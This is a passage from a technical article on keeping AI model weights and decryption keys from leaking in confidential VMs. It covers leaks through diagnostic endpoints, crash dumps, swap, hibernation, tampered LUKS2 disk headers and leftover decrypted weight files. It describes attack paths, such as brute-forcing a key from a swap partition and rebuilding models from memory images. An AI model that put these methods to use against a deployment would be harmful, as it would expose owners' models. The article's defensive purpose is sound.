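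The host may also be able to turn on a diagnostic option that the owner left off. For example, vLLM's development mode depends on an environment variable, which the host can set if the agent policy doesn't restrict variables. In SGLang, a web request is enough to turn on request dumping after the server has started, and a new attestation report would not show the change.

### Removing or closing the endpoints

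The safest fix is to leave diagnostic code out of the production build. A Go developer can include pprof only in a separate debug build, and a Java developer can leave out Actuator or disable its heap-dump endpoint. The owner can then leave the debug build off the list of builds approved to receive the real key, as with any other debug image.

If operators need a profiling or diagnostic endpoint in production, they can restrict it to the guest's loopback address, which other machines can't reach directly. Other containers in the same pod can still reach it, and a proxy inside the guest might forward outside requests to it. The proxy should therefore forward only requests for approved URL paths, such as the one for submitting prompts.

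Separate controls matter in Prometheus because monitoring data and pprof normally share a port, so opening it for one exposes both. Aqua reported the risk to the Prometheus security team, which replied that "supporting good production practices trumps protecting users from gross misconfigurations." Prometheus planned to let users switch off individual endpoints, but had not done so when Aqua wrote.

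A password is a poor defense for a heap dump. It helps against strangers, but in a confidential deployment, the administrators who normally hold monitoring passwords may be the people the model owner wants to exclude.

Many Linux systems control process tracing with a setting called ptrace_scope, which has four levels. Level 0 lets a program trace others run by the same user, level 1 generally limits it to programs it started, and level 2 requires administrator rights. Level 3 blocks attaching to any running process until the machine restarts, which suits a production guest where nobody should be debugging. Level 3 doesn't protect environment variables, because Linux applies a weaker check to reading them. The owner should also disable Python's remote-script feature in the measured image.

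The owner can limit the damage from any remaining endpoint by keeping the key out of the inference server. A small program inside the guest could fetch the key, decrypt the weights, pass them to the server and exit. A heap dump of the server would then not contain the key, although the server would still hold the weights.

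## What does a crash dump contain, and who receives it?

When a program crashes, the operating system can copy its memory to a file called a crash dump, even if the server has no heap-dump endpoint and nobody requests the dump. Engineers usually open the dump to find a bug, but it may also contain the data key or the decrypted weights if they were in memory when the program crashed.

### How a crash becomes a file

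Suppose a bug makes an inference server read an address outside its own memory. The processor blocks the read, and the Linux kernel sends the server a signal, a short notice of the fault. Some programs catch the signal and write their own report. If the server doesn't catch it, the kernel ends the process and prepares a core dump.

A system-wide setting called core_pattern determines where the dump goes. It holds either a file name or the name of a crash handler, a program that receives the dump as the kernel produces it. Ubuntu's handler is Apport. According to the security company Qualys (2025), Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 and Fedora use systemd-coredump by default. Containers use the setting of the kernel they run on. A confidential container runs on the guest's kernel, so the model owner can choose the setting and include it in the measured image.

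The kernel then selects which regions of memory to copy. By default it includes memory that the program has filled with its own data, such as the heap and the stacks (the working space of functions that are still running). It leaves out files that the program has mapped into memory and only read. If the server decrypts the weights into an ordinary buffer, the dump will include them. If the server maps a decrypted weight file instead, the dump will normally leave the weights out, but the file is another plaintext copy to protect.

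Qualys' *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025) explains that each handler then stores the dump in a fixed directory under /var/lib. If that directory is on a disk that only the guest can decrypt, the host sees ciphertext. If core_pattern is just a file name, the kernel writes the dump to the program's working directory, which may be on a Kubernetes volume that the host can read. Kubernetes also restarts crashed containers, so a server that crashes every time it loads the model can leave a series of dumps.

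A crash dump often leaves the machine where the crash happened. An administrator may attach it to a support request, a collection tool may copy it to central storage, or a crash reporter may upload it to an outside company. The recipient can be the vendor of a driver or library unrelated to the model.

### Full dumps, minidumps, kernel dumps and GPU dumps

A full core dump of a server that holds a 140 GB model in CPU memory would contain the whole model and could be slightly larger than 140 GB. A thief who got the dump wouldn't need the data key. The danger is greatest while the server is loading the model. An ordinary core dump doesn't include GPU memory, so once the server has copied the weights to the GPU and released the CPU buffers, the dump may contain only leftover parts of the weights.

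A size limit on crash dumps could cut off most of the weights and still leave the key. Recent versions of systemd-coredump save at most 32 GB by default, so they would lose most of a 140 GB dump. But the kernel normally writes memory in order of address, and a program's main heap, which may hold the key, usually comes before its largest buffers, which would hold the weights.

A minidump is much smaller. It records the processor's registers, each thread's stack and a list of the loaded libraries, and usually leaves out most of the heap. (A thread is one of the tasks that a program runs at the same time.) A server with 50 threads, each using 64 kilobytes of stack, would produce a minidump of about:

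50 × 64 kB = 3.2 MB

The dump is less than one forty-thousandth of the model's size, but it can hold 100,000 32-byte keys. It uploads in about a quarter of a second at 100 megabits per second.

Whether the minidump contains the key depends on what the program was doing when it crashed. If a function keeps the key in a local array and calls a decryption routine that crashes, the array is still on the stack, so the minidump includes it. Python keeps such values on the heap, so a minidump of Python code would usually show only the key's address, but the encryption library underneath may have its own copy. AES-256, a common cipher, expands its 32-byte key into 240 bytes before use. The first 32 bytes are the key itself, and the rest are computed from it by a fixed rule, so software can recognise an expanded key among other data.

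When the guest's kernel fails, a Linux tool called kdump can start a small second kernel that saves the memory of the first. Common settings leave out the memory of ordinary programs, including the server's key and weights. The dump still contains the kernel's own memory, which includes the key to any encrypted disk the guest has opened. If the weights are on that disk, a thief could use this key instead of the data key. kdump can also send the dump to another machine over the network.

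NVIDIA's debugging software can save a GPU core dump, which contains registers, thread details, and the process's global memory, including the model weights. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) used this feature to copy the memory of running models. Environment variables turn the feature on, so the model owner should make sure that the agent policy stops the host from setting them. The GPUs in the study had no confidential-computing mode, so the results don't show whether the feature works in CC-On mode.

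| Kind of dump | Could it contain the weights? | Could it contain the data key? |
|---|---|---|
| Full core dump | Yes, if they are in CPU memory outside a mapped file | Yes |
| Minidump | Only small fragments | Yes, if the key is on a stack or in a register |
| Kernel dump | Yes, unless a filter removes programs' memory | Yes, unless filtered; the key to an open disk usually remains |
| GPU core dump | Yes | Unlikely, unless the GPU decrypts the weights itself |

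### Dumps taken by the host

A cloud operator can also copy a virtual machine's memory from outside. If the machine is a confidential VM with its debug flag off, only the shared buffers in that copy are readable.

A dump made inside the guest has no such protection. Like a heap dump, it is plaintext before it reaches a disk or network connection. A support engineer who asks for a memory dump could therefore receive a nearly useless file if the host made it, or one that holds the data key if the guest did.

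### What crash-reporting services receive

Developers can add a crash-reporting library to a program to send error reports to an outside service. For crashes in C or C++ code, the library often uploads a minidump. For errors in Python, it sends a list of the functions that were running and can add their local variables, the program's environment and recent log messages. The contents depend on the library and its settings, so the owner should cause an error in a test build and read the report.

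Suppose a Python function stores the data key as text in a variable called k, then finds that a weight file is damaged and raises an error. An error report that includes local variables would contain the key, even though the kernel did not crash and no dump file exists. Some services remove sensitive values by looking for names such as "password", which would miss k. If the service removes values only after the upload, the key has already left the guest.

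Like request traces, these reports usually leave over the network, so blocking container logs doesn't stop them. A rule inside the guest that allows connections only to approved addresses would stop them, unless the crash-reporting service is on the approved list.

### The Microsoft signing key

The best-known account of a key stolen from a crash dump is unproven. It concerns a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several sources link to China. In May and June 2023 the group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got in by forging login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

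In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* offered an explanation. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a dump. Microsoft's dumps were supposed to leave out keys, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) had let this key in, and the company's checks had missed it. The dump had then gone from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network.

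Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but it called this "the most probable mechanism" by which the group got the key.

Microsoft corrected the account in March 2024, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft had also called moving dumps out consistent with its standard process, but now said it had merely not prohibited this at the time. It has since banned the practice.

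Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that "operational errors" had let key material leave the secure environment and that the group had accessed it in a debugging environment. This is broader than the original explanation because it allows for the key having left in some other kind of file.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider to an attacker with a quantum computer. According to the Board, the company decided soon after publishing the September account that the crash-dump theory was no more likely than the others. Microsoft admitted the inaccuracy to the Board in November 2023 but didn't tell the public for another four months. The Board objected that customers had needed the correct information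 to judge their own risk.

Theft from a crash dump is therefore unconfirmed in this case, but because of the missing logs it has not been ruled out either. The case does show that a large company with an isolated production network had no rule against taking dumps out of it and could not establish afterwards whether one had exposed a key.

The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. An old data key still decrypts stolen weights, so a model owner would need to keep the logs for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

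### Flaws in Linux crash handlers

A dump that never leaves the machine can still reach the wrong user. Some programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them, so their memory can hold secrets that this person is not allowed to see. The crash handler has to identify these programs and restrict access to their dumps. In May 2025 Qualys disclosed flaws in the crash handlers Apport (CVE-2025-5054) and systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598) that let an attacker with an ordinary account bypass this restriction.

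Both flaws are race conditions. The handler receives the dump from the kernel but looks up the program's details separately. An attacker who replaced the crashed program with an unprivileged one at the right moment could make the handler check the wrong program and give the attacker the dump. Qualys demonstrated this on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41, recovering password hashes from a small program that checks passwords. On Ubuntu, the attack captured only the first 64 kilobytes of the dump, but that was enough to recover the hashes.

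Qualys also found a more powerful attack on systemd-coredump. The kernel marks processes whose memory ordinary users shouldn't read, but systemd-coredump did not check this mark, so an attacker could read dumps from services that start with full administrator rights and then switch to the attacker's account. From these dumps, Qualys obtained password hashes and half of the private key that identifies a server to people logging in remotely.

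The flaws did not affect every system. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Debian doesn't install a crash handler by default and that the systemd-coredump flaw doesn't affect Ubuntu. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, thought the password-hash demonstration had limited real-world impact. That is reasonable for password hashes, which an attacker still has to crack, but an attacker can use a data key immediately.

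An attacker would already need to run code inside the guest to use these flaws against an inference server. The second attack is more relevant because a server might fetch the data key with administrator rights and then switch to an ordinary account for safety. If the attacker controlled another program under that account, a crash could expose the key. This scenario is an inference from the design, and Qualys does not report any use of either flaw outside its tests.

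The repaired handlers need to respect the kernel's mark and use a new kernel feature that detects a replaced process. Until operators can install the fix, they can use the kernel setting suid_dumpable to turn off dumps for privileged programs and for services that give up administrator rights.

### Rebuilding a model from memory

In a memory image, the weights from the GPU are long runs of numbers with no labels to show where one layer ends and the next begins. Oygenblik and colleagues showed in their 2024 study that software can still reconstruct a model. They developed their tool, AiP, for investigators who need to examine a model after an accident or attack and can't get a copy from its owner.

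AiP works from an image of the computer's main memory and another of the GPU's memory. It searches Python's records of its objects for the object that represents the model, then uses that object to find the names and shapes of the layers. AiP then looks for blocks of data that match those shapes and discards any that are damaged or no longer in use. Pointers in main memory show where the corresponding weights are on the GPU. The tool loads the recovered weights into an empty model with the same structure and runs it.

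The researchers tested five types of model in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for building neural networks. AiP recovered every weight in all 30 models, and the rebuilt models were exactly as accurate as the originals. Recovery took less than 11 minutes for each PyTorch model, but nearly six hours for one TensorFlow model.

These models were small, with at most 94.6 million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 740 times larger. The researchers also had complete images of both main memory and GPU memory, which is more than a single crash dump usually provides. A GPU dump alone would lack the pointers and layer shapes that AiP takes from main memory. Someone who already knew the model's structure might manage without them, but the researchers did not test this.

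Later work also recovers large language models. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents ZEN, a tool that recovers a model's program code as well as its weights. ZEN identifies the public model that the unknown model is based on, then modifies a copy of the public model until it matches the unknown one. It recovered and ran all 21 models in the test, including Llama 2 (6.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8.0 billion).

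The evidence for the Llama models is somewhat weaker than the perfect score suggests. The researchers checked by hand whether the output was reasonable on 100 text samples, which might miss small errors in the weights, whereas for image models they compared accuracy before and after recovery. A 140 GB model is nearly nine times larger than Llama 3 and often has to be split across several GPUs, while the test machine had one. A private model with no similar public model would probably be harder to run, since ZEN needs a public model to modify.

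None of this defeats memory encryption. In the ZEN study, Oygenblik and colleagues assume that no such hardware interferes with taking the image. In the AiP study, they note that a TEE restricts access to memory, but that AiP would still work on an image obtained from inside the TEE. A full dump written by the guest could provide much of that image, so model owners should treat the dump as a copy of the model even if the weights are scattered through it.

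### Protecting or avoiding dumps

The simplest protection is to make no dumps in production. The owner can set core_pattern to a handler that discards everything it receives and include this setting in the measured image. Setting the maximum dump size to zero is more familiar but less reliable, because the kernel doesn't enforce the limit when it sends a dump to a handler.

systemd-coredump can also discard dumps, but it still writes a log entry that includes the crashed program's command line and environment variables. A key in either place would therefore go into the guest's log. Crash-reporting libraries need a separate check, since they catch errors themselves and can send a report even when the kernel saves nothing.

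Without dumps, developers have less information about rare crashes. A program can instead tell Linux to leave chosen regions of memory out of its core dumps. Excluding the weight buffers would make the file much smaller and might still leave everything a developer needs. Excluding the key works less well, because the encryption library may have copied it to a stack or another buffer that the program hasn't excluded. kdump ignores these exclusions. Erasing the key once the weights are decrypted would also reduce the risk, if the program can find every copy.

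If developers need full dumps, a handler inside the guest can encrypt each one with the model owner's public key before it reaches a disk, as with logs. The FreeBSD operating system has a built-in option to encrypt kernel dumps this way. On Linux, the owner would have to add such a handler to the approved image and check that it doesn't save an unencrypted copy if encryption fails.

Encryption doesn't protect the dump from the owner's staff. An engineer who decrypts the file on a laptop has the data key, and possibly the weights, on a machine without a TEE. The private key that decrypts dumps therefore needs about as much protection as the data key.

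Microsoft's current rule against taking dumps out of production addresses this problem, but it relies on people following it during an urgent fault. Scanning dumps before they leave is a useful extra check, although Microsoft reported in March 2024 that its continuing investigation had found limitations in its scanning technology. As a stronger, technical restriction, the owner could open encrypted dumps only inside a separate attested guest that has the debugging tools but no general network access, and let engineers take out only their written findings.

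For most inference servers, a stack trace is a better default than a stored dump. The handler can extract the names and line numbers of the running functions, leave out all variables, and delete the dump. The trace can then leave the guest through the same filter as other logs. If it doesn't explain the crash, developers can collect full dumps from a replica with dummy weights. Encrypted dumps from production are then necessary only for crashes that don't occur with dummy weights.

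## Can swap, hibernation or the page cache put a secret on disk?

An operating system also copies memory to disk during normal operation, to free memory, to save the machine's state before powering off, and to store files that programs have written. A confidential VM's disk usually belongs to the host, so anything the guest writes there unencrypted can be read outside the TEE.

### How memory reaches the disk

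Linux divides memory into pages, usually 4 KiB each. When memory runs short, the kernel finds pages no program has used recently, writes them to swap and reuses the memory. Debian's *mlock.2*, a manual page on locking memory, warns that a secret in swap may remain readable long after the program has erased it from memory and exited.

A data key is a likely candidate for swapping because an inference server normally needs it only while loading the model. Loading is also when the server uses the most CPU memory. If a guest with 160 GB of memory loads 140 GB of weights into a buffer, the kernel may free space by swapping out pages the server has not used since it fetched the key.

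Hibernation saves an image of memory to disk so that the machine can power off and later resume where it stopped. The image can include every key and buffer in use at that moment.

The page cache is memory that holds the contents of files. When a program writes to a file, the data normally goes to the page cache first, and the kernel copies it to disk later, often within about 30 seconds. If a program writes a key to a temporary file and deletes the file a second later, the key may never reach the disk. If the key does reach the disk, deleting the file frees the space but usually doesn't erase the key.

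Swapping, hibernation and page caching can all happen inside a confidential VM, because the guest runs its own kernel. The guest's swap space is normally a partition or file on a virtual disk that the host provides. Pages written to that disk pass through memory shared with the host, so the host receives plaintext unless the guest encrypts its swap or disk.

Many server images have no swap, and an inference server has little reason to hibernate, but almost any guest with a writable disk uses the page cache. The owner should check that the host can't add swap. systemd can automatically activate swap partitions that it finds on the disk holding the root file system. Judging from how this feature works, a host that controls that disk's partition table might add a swap partition that the guest then activates. The owner can prevent this by turning off automatic swap activation in the measured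 image.

### Why a tmpfs file can reach swap

By default, Linux may swap data in tmpfs, a file system kept in memory, to disk when memory is short, according to the kernel documentation. That data can include keys, which developers often put in tmpfs to keep them off the disk. Kubernetes does this with mounted Secrets.

A 32-byte key file occupies one page. If the server reads it once at start-up, the page then sits idle and can be swapped out like any other. The tmpfs mount option `noswap` prevents this. According to *tmpfs.5* (Chamberlain, 2023), the option was added in Linux 6.4, so a guest with an older kernel needs another way to keep the file out of swap.

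### Locking a key in memory

A program can call the function mlock to keep chosen pages out of swap. Linux limits how much memory an ordinary program can lock, and manpath.be's *mlock(2)* explains that the call fails if the program exceeds its quota. A program that ignores the error keeps running with its key unlocked, so the key can still be written to swap. Programs with a particular administrative privilege are exempt from the limit. Recent kernels set the default quota at 8 MiB, which is enough for keys but far too small for 140 GB of weights.

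mlock has other gaps. A child process doesn't inherit its parent's locks. Locks also apply to whole pages and don't accumulate, so if two secrets share a page and the program unlocks one, it unlocks both. And Debian's manual notes that suspending a computer to disk saves a copy of memory regardless of locks.

The most common failure is probably a copy that the program's author didn't know about. Suppose an inference server reserves a page for the data key and locks it. The key arrives from the KMS over TLS, in Base64 form:

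1. The TLS library decrypts the response into its own buffer.
2. A parser copies the encoded key into a text object.
3. The server decodes the text and places the 32-byte key in the locked page.
4. The encryption library stores its expanded copy, which begins with the key itself, in its own memory.

The server has locked only the copy of the key from step 3. As the weights fill the guest's memory, the kernel could write any of the other three copies to swap. The host could then find the key on its disk, even though the locked page stayed in memory.

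Finding it wouldn't take long. As with a heap dump, a host that has the encrypted weights can test every possible key against them. A 16 GB swap partition contains about 16 billion candidates. At 10 million tests per second, a plausible rate for one processor core, the search takes:

16,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

The server could call mlockall, which locks all of a program's memory, including memory it allocates later. On a guest with little spare memory, this is impractical for a program that also holds the weights. mlockall works better in a small helper program that handles the key and decrypts the weights in pieces.

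### Secret memory areas

Linux 5.14 added a stricter option, memfd_secret, which creates a region of memory that the kernel also removes from its own page tables. Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)* explains that the kernel never swaps the region out and that the machine can't hibernate while any program has one open. The feature has been on by default since Linux 6.5.

The region counts towards the same quota as memory locked with mlock, and a program would still need copies of the key in ordinary memory. According to the manual, a program can't pass pointers to the region in system calls, so it would have to receive the key into ordinary memory and then copy it across. An encryption library would still put its expanded copy of the key wherever it normally allocates memory.

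On some Arm systems, the call used to succeed without hiding the region from the kernel. A Linux kernel change by Patrick Roy makes it return an error there. Owners who use Arm processors should therefore test the feature on their exact kernel, and the program should refuse to load the key if the call fails.

### Encrypting or disabling swap

A guest can encrypt its swap with a random key that it generates at boot and keeps only in memory. When the guest shuts down, the key is lost and the old swap data becomes unreadable. This protects every swapped copy of the data key, including any the developer missed. It also rules out ordinary hibernation to that swap, because the machine would need the lost key to resume.

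Disabling swap is simpler and suits most inference servers, whose memory needs are predictable. But if memory runs out, the kernel has to kill a program, and the server may have to load the model again. If a program maps a file into memory and changes it, the kernel still writes the changes to disk, even with swap disabled and those pages locked.

A production guest is safest when its measured image has no swap and no hibernation support, and when it mounts tmpfs with `noswap` in case somebody enables swap later. If a workload needs swap, the guest should encrypt it.

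### The BitLocker hibernation flaw

Encryption protects a hibernation file only if the operating system applies it. In January 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-21210, that could make Windows write the file unencrypted on a disk protected by BitLocker, its disk-encryption system. *Windows 11 Hibernation on ARM64* says that BitLocker keeps most of the file's contents confidential, so a failure there would expose them.

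BitLocker commonly uses AES-XTS, a form of disk encryption. An attacker without the key can alter an encrypted block so that it decrypts to random data, but can't choose what that data will be. Cyber Security News' *Windows BitLocker Vulnerability(CVE-2025-21210) Exploited in Randomization Attack* describes how Maxim Suhanov, the forensics expert who found the flaw, used this to corrupt the registry key that holds the crash-dump settings. This disables the driver that encrypts hibernation images, so Windows writes the next image to disk as plaintext.

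In *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities*, a survey published by the forensics company Elcomsoft, Afonin (2026) notes that an investigator can easily extract the disk's encryption key from such an image. The attack therefore exposes the rest of the disk as well as the contents of memory.

Microsoft's *Windows BitLocker Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) records no exploitation at the time of publication, despite the word "exploited" in the news headline, though Microsoft rated future exploitation as more likely. It scored the flaw at only 4.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs repeated physical access to the victim's hard disk. That requirement would be much easier to meet with a confidential VM, because the host can normally read and change the guest's virtual disk at any time. No source reports the attack against a confidential VM, but Linux guests had a related weakness.

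### How a guest could be tricked into storing plaintext

Many confidential VMs encrypt their disks with LUKS2, the current Linux disk-encryption format. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* disclosed flaws in eight confidential computing systems that use it. A host could give a guest a specially prepared disk on which the guest would store its secrets without real protection.

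A LUKS2 disk begins with a header, followed by the encrypted data. A random volume key encrypts the data, and the header stores copies of that key in keyslots, each encrypted under a passphrase or token. The header also specifies the cipher for the keyslots and the cipher for the data. This design works when a laptop is stolen, because the owner won't use the disk again after the thief has changed it. But the host of a confidential VM can change the header and return the disk to the VM.

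LUKS2 doesn't authenticate the header, and it accepted a "null cipher", which ignores the key and returns data unchanged. Trail of Bits describes two ways to use this:

- **A null cipher in the keyslot.** The host creates a disk with a volume key of its own and stores that key in an unencrypted keyslot. Any passphrase opens it, so the guest's real passphrase appears to work. The guest then encrypts its data with a key that the host knows. The host needs no information about the guest's keys.
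- **A null cipher for the data.** The host takes a header that the guest created earlier and leaves the keyslot alone, but changes the data cipher to null. The guest unlocks the keyslot with its real passphrase and then writes plaintext to the disk.

In both cases the disk opens without an error. The host can also put its own files on the disk before the guest starts, which could affect what the guest runs.

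Changing the header this way puts whatever the guest writes next at risk, but it doesn't decrypt data already stored under the guest's original volume key. Encrypted weights would stay protected by their own data key, but a decrypted model cache, a crash dump or a saved copy of the data key would be readable. An older flaw, CVE-2021-4122, was worse in this respect. Trail of Bits notes that it involved a similar problem and allowed a whole disk to be decrypted silently during automatic recovery.

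### Affected products and fixes

Seven of the eight systems have a patch:

| System | How the developers fixed it |
|---|---|
| Flashbots tdx-init, Fortanix Salmiac | The guest checks that nobody has changed the header since it was created |
| Edgeless Constellation, Oasis ROFL, dstack, Cosmian VM, Secret Network | The guest checks the header's settings and rejects unsafe ones |
| Confidential Containers | The developers said the affected code was not in production use and that they would take account of the finding as they finished it |

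OSV's *GHSA-hq76-6gh2-5g4q* (2025) rates the severity of the Constellation flaw at 8.3 out of 10 and lists version 2.24.0 as the fix. The fix for dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TEEs, is version 0.5.4. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59054* warns that the flaw could disclose dstack's keys for WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted network connections.

Edgeless Systems' Contrast was also vulnerable. When its initializer found an existing LUKS disk, it treated the disk as its own from before a pod restart. According to Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used*, the initializer then treated the disk as protected if it opened successfully. GitLab's *GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h* (2025) lists 1.12.1 as the fixed version.

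Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws. An attacker needs write access to the disk to exploit them, and the threat model assumes the host has that access.

The developers of cryptsetup, the standard tool for opening LUKS disks, fixed only part of the problem. Since version 2.8.1, cryptsetup opens a null-cipher keyslot only if the passphrase is empty. The developers had added the same restriction for the older LUKS1 format in version 1.6.8, to stop attackers from using faked headers. Version 2.8.1 still accepts a null cipher for the data. The maintainers told Trail of Bits that null ciphers matter for compatibility and that LUKS was not intended to detect tampering in this setting.

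Trail of Bits dates the release of cryptsetup 2.8.1 to 19 October 2025, but the project's change log gives 19 August. The August date is almost certainly right, because a changelog in Oracle's package repository lists the version on 3 September.

Updating cryptsetup is therefore not enough. The guest also has to copy the header into its own memory, check that copy, and use it to open the disk. If the guest checked the header on the disk and then read it again to open the disk, the host could replace the header in between.

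Trail of Bits prefers to check the header with a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can produce. It detects any change. Checking individual settings instead works with existing disks but depends on the developer listing every dangerous option. Trail of Bits' sample script accepts only one keyslot and one data segment, requires AES-XTS for both, and rejects unexpected flags. A guest can also include the header's settings in its attestation evidence, so the KMS can check them before releasing the disk key.

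Model owners also need to remove unpatched images from their list of approved measurements, or the host could still start one and receive the key.

### What an encrypted disk still leaves open

A valid header doesn't prove that the guest created the disk. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes an attack on systems that lock the disk key to a virtual TPM. The host obtains the TPM's public key, encrypts a copy of the operating system under a volume key it has recorded, and locks that volume key to the TPM. The guest then boots normally from a disk the host can read. Checking the cipher settings would find nothing wrong, because they are all genuine.

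Red Hat also describes an attack that unlocks a genuine disk. If many customers use the same public operating-system image, a host can boot that image with its own login details. The measurements may still match the expected values, in which case the virtual TPM releases the key. With attestation-gated release, the owner can avoid both attacks by using a passphrase that comes only from the KMS, provided the release policy rejects a guest configured by the host.

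Even if the key is secret and the header is sound, the host can tamper with the data. By default, Linux disk encryption doesn't detect altered blocks. LUKS2 has an option that does, but cryptsetup's *v2.8.0 ReleaseNotes* still describe it as experimental. The host can also restore an older version of a block. Red Hat points out that authentication doesn't prevent this, because the host can restore the matching old authentication tag too. Red Hat knows of no good defense in Linux at present.

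With the default cipher, writing the same data to the same place on the disk produces the same ciphertext. A host that takes repeated snapshots can therefore see which blocks have changed and when one has returned to an earlier value. This reveals patterns of use but does not expose the key or the weights.

An inference server can avoid most of these problems by not keeping a writable disk between runs. The encrypted weights can be stored on a read-only volume, with a hash in the measured configuration that lets the guest detect any change. If the server needs temporary disk space, the guest can format it with a new random key at every start, so it never has to trust a header from the host.

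## Where do decrypted weight files remain after loading?

Most model-loading software loads weights from ordinary files, so the easiest way to use it with encrypted weights is to decrypt them to disk first. The inference server uses the decrypted file for only a few minutes at start-up, but the file can stay on disk for months if nobody deletes it. Anyone who copies it gets the model without needing the data key or passing attestation.

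### Counting the copies of a 140 GB model

In Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a product for running models on Kubernetes, the model server downloads the model from cloud storage and then, according to Red Hat, runs it locally. Suppose a team adds encryption to a similar loading process by decrypting the download to a second file. Its inference software also needs the weights in its own format, split across several GPUs, so a conversion program writes them out again.

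| Step | New plaintext copy | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Download the ciphertext | None | Not needed |
| Decrypt to a file | 140 GB on disk, often partly in the page cache as well | Somebody has to delete the file; the kernel reuses the cached pages when it needs memory |
| Read the file into the framework | Up to 140 GB in the program's memory, or little extra if the program maps the file | The program releases the memory, usually without clearing it |
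| Convert and divide the weights | Another 140 GB on disk, or 70 GB if the conversion halves the precision | Somebody has to delete the files |
| Copy to the GPUs | 140 GB in GPU memory | The server releases it when it exits |

Once the server is ready, it uses only the copy on the GPUs. Two more complete copies, 280 GB in total, are still on disk, and this start-up process never deletes them.

The team could delete the decrypted file after loading, but a crash during loading would skip that step. On Linux, a program can open the file and delete its name immediately. It can still read the data, and the kernel frees the space when the program closes the file or crashes. This works for a loader the team wrote itself, but many frameworks start several processes that each open the file by name, which fails once the name is deleted.

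The danger from a leftover file depends on where it is stored. The host can read one on an ordinary Kubernetes volume, but not one on a disk that the guest encrypts or in a tmpfs that stays out of swap. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* for confidential inference requires that weights be readable only inside protected CPU and GPU memory, which rules out a plaintext file on the host's disk but not the other two options.

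### The Hugging Face cache

Many inference programs download models through Hugging Face's software library, which caches the files to avoid downloading them again. By default, the files go into a hidden folder in the user's home directory, according to Hugging Face's *Cache management*. In a container, that folder normally lasts only until the container is deleted. But downloading 140 GB takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, so teams often put the cache on a persistent volume.

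Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, a guide to an earlier version of the library, explains that the library never deletes cached files by itself, so it keeps the old version of a model when it downloads a new one. If a team retrains all the weights of a 140 GB model every month, the cache will hold 1.68 TB after a year, including eleven versions that the server no longer uses.

The cache's layout also makes it easy to miss the weights when deleting a model. The library stores each file's contents in a folder called "blobs", under a name derived from the file's hash. A second folder, "snapshots", holds links with the familiar file names. An administrator who searches for the weight files by name will find the links, and deleting them leaves the weights in place. Hugging Face's cleaning tool removes the contents too, but only if no remaining version of the model uses them.

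If the team uploaded ciphertext, the download cache also holds ciphertext, so it poses little risk. The cache exposes plaintext weights if the team downloads an unencrypted model, even over a secure connection, or if its script writes the decrypted file next to the encrypted one. The cache-cleaning tool may not list a file that the script added.

### Other places where weights stay

The table describes the files that other parts of a serving system normally keep. Its entries are inferred from how such tools generally work, not from reported thefts. Settings vary, so an owner should inspect the files a test run leaves behind.

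| Location | What it normally holds | When the contents go away |
|---|---|---|
| Converted inference engine | Weights and compiled code | When somebody deletes the file |
| Compiler cache | Compiled code and descriptions of the model's calculations | When somebody deletes it or the software replaces it |
| Shared memory | Data passed between processes, sometimes including weights | When the programs release it, or at the latest when the guest stops |
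| Model cache on the node | Downloaded model files | When the cache needs space or an administrator clears it |
| Container scratch volume | Anything a program writes there | When Kubernetes removes the pod |
| Checkpoint | Weights, often with the extra data needed to resume training | When somebody deletes it |
| Volume snapshot | The whole volume at one moment, including deleted files that nothing has overwritten | When somebody deletes the snapshot |

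An inference engine is a version of the model optimised for a particular type of GPU. The engine file usually contains a full set of weights, though its extension may be unfamiliar. Some tools can build an engine without weights and add them at start-up, which suits a confidential deployment because the engine can stay on disk while the weights remain encrypted.

A compiler cache is usually less sensitive because it stores the GPU code that a framework has generated, which takes the weights as input. However, some compilers can treat weights as constants and build them into the output. Cache size is a rough warning sign. Compiled code seldom exceeds a few gigabytes, so a 140 GB model would be obvious, but a small part of the model would be harder to notice.

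A model cache on the node runs outside the TEE, so it should never have the data key and should hold only ciphertext. An operator might still cache decrypted files because they load faster. Kubernetes also keeps a pod's scratch volume when a container crashes and restarts, so a plaintext file written before the crash remains after the restart. In an ordinary cluster, the volume is on the node's disk by default. Confidential-container software can put it inside the guest instead, but the owner needs to check that it does.

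Conversion tools can write plaintext outside the guest. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* shows how to convert a model for Tensorizer, a library for loading models quickly from the cloud company CoreWeave. The sample command saves the converted weights in a cloud storage bucket. Tensorizer supports encryption, but the command includes no encryption key, so a developer who copied it would probably upload the whole model as plaintext.

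It is better to convert the model before it reaches the production server. An owner who encrypts weights inside an attested builder can also convert them there and encrypt only the final files. The server then doesn't need to write a second copy.

### Why deleting a file does not erase it

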